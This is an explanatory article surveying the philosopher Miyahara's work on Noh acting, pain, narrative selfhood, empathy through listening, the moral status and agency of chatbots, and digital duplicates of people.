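Zeami also described the state of mind of an actor performing well. It combines *mushin*, or "no-mind", in which the mind is empty of thoughts, with *riken no ken*, "seeing with a separate seeing", in which actors see themselves with the same mind as the audience. The two seem hard to combine because, on the usual interpretation, which Yusa shares in *Riken no Ken*, actors mentally adopt the audience's viewpoint, and if they are imagining how they look, their minds are not empty.

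In 2022 Miyahara and Miguel Segundo-Ortin of Utrecht University proposed that riken no ken is a kind of perception. They pointed out that a Noh stage projects into the auditorium, so people watch from several angles, and no actor could imagine all their views at once. They think a trained actor directly feels whether the performance is going well. If the dancing does not fit the music, for instance, the actor feels the discord and corrects it, much as people in a lift feel that someone is too close. Experienced audience members feel the same discord because they have learned the same artistic standards. In this sense the actor and the audience are of the same mind, though they see the stage from different places. Miyahara describes this work as a way of bringing out the perceptual habits within a skill.

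The proposal makes it much easier to see how an actor could have both states at once. It fits less well with Zeami's remark that actors should know how they look from behind, since an actor could keep perfect time with the music while wearing a crooked costume. Miyahara and Segundo-Ortin also allow that actors may imagine the audience's view unconsciously, which would be compatible with an empty mind.

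### Pain

According to PhilPeople, Miyahara's 2019 paper also treats pain as an embodied response to a situation, shaped in part by society and culture. He argues against the two leading philosophical theories of pain. Representationalists think that pain represents something, such as damage to the body, while imperativists think that it is more like a command to protect the part that hurts. Miyahara finds three assumptions behind both theories, which he calls internalist, brain-body and semantic. Roughly, these are that pain occurs inside the person, that it involves only the brain and the rest of the body, and that it has a meaning, as a sentence does.

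A toddler who falls over and looks at a parent before crying seems to fit this view, though crying is not the same as being in pain. Someone could agree that company and culture affect how people behave when hurt, and even how much it hurts, and still believe the pain itself is in the nervous system. Toothache in the middle of the night is a harder case for Miyahara, because there may be nothing in the situation to respond to except the tooth.

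### Habits and life stories

Some philosophers think that people make themselves who they are partly by telling stories about their lives, while others think that bodily experience shapes the self. In a paper published online in 2023, Miyahara and Shogo Tanaka ask how this storytelling and bodily experience are related. They say that earlier researchers were unclear about what they meant by embodiment. Their own answer relies on Merleau-Ponty's idea that the body acquires habits by dealing with its surroundings over time.

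They argue that these habits affect both the content and the form of people's stories. People also tell stories with their bodies, in a particular setting and according to social and cultural habits. For example, a retired nurse might still wake at five and notice who looks unwell on the bus. She might describe her life as one of looking after people, in anecdotes she has learned to tell at family dinners.

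In another paper, Miyahara and Tanaka argue that the embodied self and the narrative self are each grounded in the other, rather than being separate layers that merely interact. The nurse's habits support her story, and someone who thinks of herself as a carer will probably go on noticing who needs help. But a philosopher who believes in separate layers could say the same about her. Miyahara and Tanaka need to show that neither self could exist without the other, not just that they influence each other. Babies are an obvious difficulty, since they have bodily habits long before they can tell stories.

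Miyahara and Tanaka introduced the term "narrative imprisonment" in 2025 for cases in which a life story damages someone's well-being by limiting who they can be and what they can do. According to PhilPeople, they give two causes. One is that nobody makes up a life story entirely alone, and the versions a culture offers may not suit the person who adopts them. The other is overidentification, in which people stick too rigidly to the character they play in their own story.

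For example, an eldest daughter might grow up as "the strong one" in her family. Relatives praise her for it, and she has heard many stories about daughters like that. When she becomes ill, she does not ask for help, because that is not the sort of person she is.

The idea describes a familiar kind of unhappiness, but the limits a story sets aren't always harmful. A doctor who could never imagine abandoning a patient is also restricted by a story, and may be better off for it. Miyahara and Tanaka allow for this by counting only stories that harm the person. But it can be hard to tell whether the story is causing the harm. Perhaps the daughter doesn't ask for help because she knows her family would refuse, in which case changing her story would do her little good.

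### Listening

Miyahara and Seisuke Hayakawa's "Empathy through Listening" (2025) is about listening to other people's stories. People who want empathy often ask someone to listen to them. On a simulation theory of empathy, listening might seem only to supply material for the imagination. If a friend tells you she has lost her job, you imagine losing yours, and the more she tells you, the more accurately you can imagine it.

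Miyahara and Hayakawa argue that listening is an embodied action that plays a significant part in taking another person's perspective. According to the 2023 grant report, Miyahara thinks that empathy depends on habits of interacting with people, above all a habit of being receptive to them. For example, you might assume that a friend is worried about money when she is in fact ashamed, or even relieved. A receptive listener gives her time to say so instead of hurrying to comfort her about the wrong thing.

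A simulation theorist could accept all of this as good advice on how to simulate accurately. Miyahara also allows for imagination. In the report, he writes that receptivity keeps people's imaginings about others from becoming self-centred and helps fit them to the other person's needs. So the two sides may agree about what good listeners do, and disagree only about whether listening is part of empathy or a preparation for it. A similar question came up about whether eye movements are part of seeing.

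Miyahara and Hayakawa claim only that simulation theories fail to capture one form of empathy. Feeling for characters in novels, who cannot be listened to, is therefore not a counterexample. Their argument would benefit most from a case in which two people have the same information and imagine the same things, but only the one who listens well empathises. The other might be a friend who takes in every word while scrolling through a phone, although a simulation theorist would doubt that this friend was imagining much.

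## Chatbots, agency and human value

A good listener takes other people's requests seriously, and chatbots now make requests too. In June 2022, after more than six months of talking to Google's language model LaMDA, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that it was sentient and deserved moral treatment. According to Lemoine, LaMDA wanted Google to get its consent before experimenting on it, call it an employee rather than property, and consider its well-being. Google replied that there was no evidence of sentience, and most experts agreed.

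In *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, Miyahara and Shimizu use this case to ask whether people should treat chatbots with moral consideration. They take a virtue ethics approach, asking how a person of good character would behave towards a chatbot. The usual approach is to look for some property in the machine, such as a capacity to suffer. The manuscript appeared online in November 2024 and the chapter in 2026.

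Miyahara had already recommended this approach to Japanese AI researchers at a conference in the same month as Lemoine's announcement. *Exploring a virtue-ethics approach to AI ethics* (Miyahara, 2022) used the philosopher Shannon Vallor's work on care robots as a case study. Vallor asks, among other things, what carers might lose if robots took over their work, a question that is easy to miss if you think only about the patient's safety. Miyahara claimed that virtue ethics can identify problems that other approaches overlook and guide how people develop and introduce AI systems.

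### Kicking robots and ignoring chatbots

Virtue ethicists have two arguments for treating social robots well, and neither requires robots to feel anything. Miyahara and Shimizu illustrate one, the moral cultivation argument, with a 2015 video in which researchers at Boston Dynamics kick a robot to show how robust it is.

According to this argument, people who get used to kicking robots may become crueller in general. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Miyahara's co-author on the *Karate Kid* paper, has made a similar argument about voice assistants. An assistant never judges or questions its user, so the user always has the upper hand, and Cappuccio and his co-authors fear that this will make people self-indulgent and less empathetic.

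The moral character argument concerns what kicking a robot shows about the person now, whatever its later effects. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, even one that cannot suffer. Cappuccio also accepts this argument. He spoke on living well with artificial agents at a March 2023 workshop for which CHAIN (2023) listed Miyahara as the contact.

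People cannot kick a chatbot that has no body, but they can insult it or ignore its requests. Miyahara and Shimizu focus on ignored requests, since Lemoine thought Google was wrong to ignore them.

They doubt that the cultivation argument applies. Talking to a chatbot is quite different from talking to a person, so a habit of ignoring chatbots may not carry over to people. Research on whether violent video games make players violent has had mixed results. This leaves the argument unproven but does not refute it. Chatbots imitate conversation much more closely than most games imitate fighting, so habits formed with chatbots might carry over more easily.

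Miyahara and Shimizu reject the character argument, although it looks more promising at first because a compassionate person listens when someone asks for better treatment. They point out that, for Aristotle, people can take a good quality too far. Being pleasant to friends is usually good, but not when a friend makes a discriminatory remark. Aristotle calls the ability to judge such situations practical wisdom. Someone who responds with the same compassion to every plea, without considering where it came from, lacks this wisdom. Miyahara and Shimizu therefore conclude that taking a chatbot's requests at face value is a moral failing rather than a virtue.

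This argument works against Lemoine, but less well against Sparrow and Cappuccio. They think kicking a robot is bad even when the person knows that it feels nothing, so knowing that a chatbot is artificial cannot settle how to treat it. Perhaps both sides are right. Refusing to make LaMDA an employee does not seem cruel, but spending an evening humiliating a chatbot for fun might be. The chapter does not discuss insults, so it only partly answers whether chatbots deserve considerate treatment.

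### Telling people from chatbots

Practical wisdom here means being able to tell a genuine social interaction from an artificial one, and Miyahara and Shimizu think it takes two abilities.

One is to step back from direct perception of other minds. If you see someone with her arms full of boxes pressing a door handle with her elbow, you immediately perceive that she wants to open the door. People normally trust such impressions. They sometimes doubt the details, for example when a friend smiles at someone she despises, but they hardly ever doubt that the other person has a mind. Until recently this was safe, because very few lifeless things gave the impression of having a mind. Chatbots do give that impression because, unlike books, they use language to respond to people, so people now need to notice their habit of trusting it and sometimes resist it. The impression may remain, just as an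 actor still looks sad to an audience that knows he is acting.

The other ability is to keep in mind what came earlier in the interaction. During a quarrel, your partner's hostility may seem unreasonable until you remember that you raised your voice first. Similarly, Lemoine asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and LaMDA then said it wanted everyone to know it was a person. The writer Janelle Shane made fun of this by asking another language model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel. GPT-3 described running, jumping and eating a lot of food. Nobody would conclude that GPT-3 is a squirrel, and Miyahara and Shimizu see no more reason to believe LaMDA about its feelings.

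The squirrel example illustrates why a chatbot's descriptions of itself are poor evidence, but it does not show that there is nothing to describe, since people also say they have feelings when asked. The chapter also stresses that chatbots only respond to what users give them. This is less true of an AI agent that works for hours on one instruction, because much of what it writes responds to its own earlier output or to results from other programs.

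A bigger difficulty is that both abilities help people recognize when to be suspicious, but not decide what to conclude. For that, Miyahara and Shimizu rely on broad agreement among experts that current systems are most likely not sentient. If the experts changed their minds, it might be practically wise to listen. Aristotle thought people could have too little of a good quality as well as too much, so ignoring a machine that could suffer would also be a failure of wisdom.

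Some philosophers would also object to dividing interactions into genuine and artificial ones. In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, AbuMusab argues that the ability to hold a conversation is enough to make a chatbot a social agent. AbuMusab and John Symons add in *Social Agency for Artifacts* (2024) that this kind of social agency is unlike the human kind and needs its own framework. On that view, someone could treat a chatbot as a social agent without treating it as a person. Voinea, Register and colleagues compare chatbots to characters in novels and video games. Someone can be fond of a chatbot without being confused about what it is, just as people cry over a novel without mistaking the character for a real person.

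The chapter is also a little hard to reconcile with Miyahara's own account of other minds. He says people usually understand others without inference, but working out from earlier messages whether anyone is there looks very much like inference. His account can allow this, since he accepts that people sometimes infer, but they will have to do it more often as chatbots spread. Designers could make this easier by stopping chatbots from claiming to have feelings. The chapter is mainly about what users should learn, although Miyahara's 2022 paper said that virtue ethics could also guide developers.

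### Is a chatbot one thing?

In a March 2026 talk, Miyahara gave his own reason for denying that chatbots are agents, meaning things that act rather than just have things happen to them. He named Patrick Butlin and Leonard Dung as philosophers who think some current AI systems are already agents.

Butlin argued in 2023 that systems that learn from rewards can meet the conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Developers often train chatbots partly this way. Dung, who co-edited the book containing the chatbot chapter, proposed in 2025 that systems be compared along several dimensions of agency, such as how autonomous they are and how far ahead they can plan. A chatbot might then have some degree of agency without matching a person's.

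Sceptics usually argue about abilities too. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, questions whether language models are agents and proposes keeping the word for systems that things can be "up to". Miyahara thinks that chatbots fail a more basic requirement, whatever they can do, because a chatbot is not one distinct thing. His argument goes roughly like this:

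1. Only an individual can be an agent.
2. Dividing an individual does not produce more individuals of the same kind.
3. Dividing an AI chatbot always produces more chatbots of the same kind.
4. So an AI chatbot is not an individual, and therefore not an agent.

He calls the test in the second step "formal atomicity". If someone cuts a dog in half, neither piece is a dog. But if a company runs a chatbot on one computer, starts a second copy on another, and sends half of its users to each, both halves of the service are complete chatbots. In this respect a chatbot is more like water than like a dog, since half a bucket of water is still water.

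Miyahara's publication list on PhilPeople includes no paper version of the argument. A paper might address the following objections, none of which comes from a published critic.

It is not clear what is being divided. The model is a large file of numbers produced by training, and if you cut it in half, neither half will normally work. A single running copy will normally fail too if you remove half its memory. A conversation can continue in two directions, but only because each branch gets all the earlier text. Starting a second copy of a chatbot also duplicates it rather than dividing it. If a machine could make a perfect duplicate of a dog, nobody would conclude that the dog had never been an individual.

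Only the service as a whole divides in the way Miyahara describes. People may usually mean the service when they say "the chatbot", but a supporter of Butlin or Dung can say that the agent is the running copy, or that copy during one conversation. Miyahara would have to explain why neither is an individual.

Some living things seem to fail the test as well. Gardeners grow new plants from cuttings, and each half of certain flatworms, when cut in two, grows into a complete worm. Perhaps it doesn't matter if a geranium is not an agent. But a flatworm hunts and moves away from light, and a test that excludes it is stricter than most people who study animals would accept. Even the single cell, which enactivists use as their model of an autonomous system, reproduces by dividing.

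Miyahara could reply that half a flatworm is not yet a flatworm, because it has to grow the missing parts. It does this itself, whereas an engineer has to start the second chatbot. This is a better answer than insisting on indivisibility, and it fits something he wrote four years earlier.

### Who draws the line?

In *Who tailors the blanket?*, Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono (2022) criticise the use of Markov blankets to mark where an organism ends. The commentary is not about AI, but it offers a different account of what makes something an individual.

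Their main example is the cell. Its chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds in place the chemicals that react. When food is scarce, the cell also has to move towards places with more glucose to get what it needs to maintain this boundary. Suzuki and colleagues object that the theory behind Markov blankets, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, leaves out how such action helps to make the boundary. They write that a Markov blanket at most matches the result of this process.

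Suzuki and colleagues apply the same idea to minds. In a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to remember things. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Suzuki and colleagues add that Otto has to learn to use the notebook, and keep using it until carrying it around and writing things down is a habit, because his memory loss alone does not make it part of his mind.

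A chatbot does not make its own boundary. Engineers decide how many copies to run, and users decide when a conversation starts and ends. This is a stronger reason to deny that chatbots are individuals than the fact that they come in copies, and the same test correctly counts flatworms as individuals even though they can be divided. But the test would make formal atomicity unnecessary, because individuality would depend on whether a thing makes its own boundary, not on whether it can be divided. It also has the odd consequence that if Otto replaced his notebook with a chatbot and came to rely on it in the same way, the chatbot might become part of him instead of being an agent in its own right.

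Miyahara would still need to show that only individuals can be agents. A system might pursue goals and learn from its mistakes even if somebody else decided where it begins and ends. Companies sign contracts and sue each other, and one company can split into two. Anyone who thinks that companies act will reject either the first or the second step of his argument. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to treating agency purely as a property of individuals. They also attack the hype about AI agents, so they share some of Miyahara's scepticism but reject his starting assumption.

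The argument is also harder to apply to AI agents that run for a long time. An agent that had managed a shop's orders for a month, with its own notes and email account, would have a history, and half of its files would be useless without the other half. It would therefore seem more like one thing than a chatbot service does. But an engineer could copy it, notes included, and by the next day the two copies would have dealt with different customers. If copying counts as dividing, the agent fails Miyahara's test, as a chatbot does; otherwise it may pass. According to the abstract of the talk, which covers only chatbots, artificial agents may be possible in future, but the first step must be to build systems with "intrinsic individuality".

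### Copies of people

Companies can also make chatbots that imitate a particular person, for instance by training a language model on that person's writing. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, Danaher and Nyholm (2024) ask whether such duplicates could make people less valuable by making them less scarce. They start from the idea that a person's value depends partly on scarcity, though they regard this as open to dispute.

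Danaher and Nyholm distinguish two kinds of scarcity. Instrumental scarcity concerns what someone is useful for. A teacher who is unusually good at explaining statistics has it, and a chatbot that taught the same way would reduce it. Intrinsic scarcity concerns the fact that there is only one of each person. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that duplicates may reduce instrumental scarcity to some extent, with very different effects in different cases. They think duplicates do not reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even increase it, perhaps as cheap prints can make people care more about the original painting.

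In a 2025 reply listed on PhilPeople, Miyahara argues that this division misses a third kind, "functional scarcity". The name suggests a scarcity of people who fill a particular role. For example, a woman might settle the quarrels in her family. Her skill is not rare, and she would still be a unique person if she stopped, but nobody else does this for her family. If her relatives began taking their arguments to a chatbot that imitated her, she would lose something that neither of the other two kinds of scarcity quite describes.

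Danaher and Nyholm might say that it fits their division after all. If her relatives value her because the quarrels end, her scarcity is instrumental, and if they want her in particular, it is intrinsic. To keep functional scarcity separate, Miyahara needs cases in which having a role matters in some further way. A person's place in a family or team probably offers the best cases, since people can mind losing it even when someone else does the job equally well.

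Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, concluded that Danaher and Nyholm's claim about scarcity has no support. If so, adding a third kind of scarcity improves the classification but gives no reason to worry. Sweeney (2024), in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, argues that digital copies cannot make people less scarce, but that using them can still undermine the value of being unique.

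Functional scarcity may be the idea best able to withstand these criticisms. A chatbot that imitates a teacher does not add another teacher, and by Miyahara's own test it would not even be an individual, but it can take over some of the teaching. Roles can therefore become less scarce even though the number of people stays the same. The idea still needs an argument that losing a role makes someone less valuable as a person, not just less needed.

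### Speaking to a wider audience

Imitations of real people were also the subject of a public event in Sapporo in October 2025, at which Miyahara was the guest. Hokkaido University's announcement, *AI時代、どうしたい？* (2025; roughly, "What do you want to do in the age of AI?"), describes AI as somewhere between people and things. The organisers' wording is softer than that of the chatbot chapter, which treats chatbots as objects that can seem like people. The two descriptions are consistent if "between" refers to how people experience AI rather than what it is.

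In the same month, CHAIN (2025) announced an interview with Miyahara in the university's web magazine about what people can learn from philosophy about their relationship with AI.

Miyahara and Shimizu organised an academic workshop in February 2025 on moral and legal questions about machines that seem to have agency. The main speaker, David Gunkel, defends robot rights on the basis of how people relate to robots. CHAIN's *Hokkaido Workshop on Philosophy and Ethics of AI* (2025) also invited proposals on the design of such machines and on how different cultures see them. Gunkel's approach directly challenges the chatbot chapter, because he holds that how people relate to a machine can matter morally even if they know what it is.

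In July 2025 Miyahara and Martin Sand of Delft University of Technology led a seminar on predictions about AI and society. Its web page, *令和7年度 日本学術振興会二国間交流事業(セミナー)採択課題* (2025), criticises both utopian and dystopian forecasts for often treating the future as already decided by technology. The participants also wanted to study how such forecasts affect what people think and do now. That question is reasonable, but answering it cannot show whether a forecast is right. A warning about AI might exaggerate the technology's power and still identify a real danger.

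The public event in October was more practical. It was free and took place in a bookshop near the station, with room for forty people. The organisers planned to ask participants to imagine a future in which AI versions of real people were common, such as a copy that goes to work for you, a dead relative you can talk to, or a favourite celebrity who answers you. Participants would then try to describe what tempted and frightened them about it, and Miyahara would respond.
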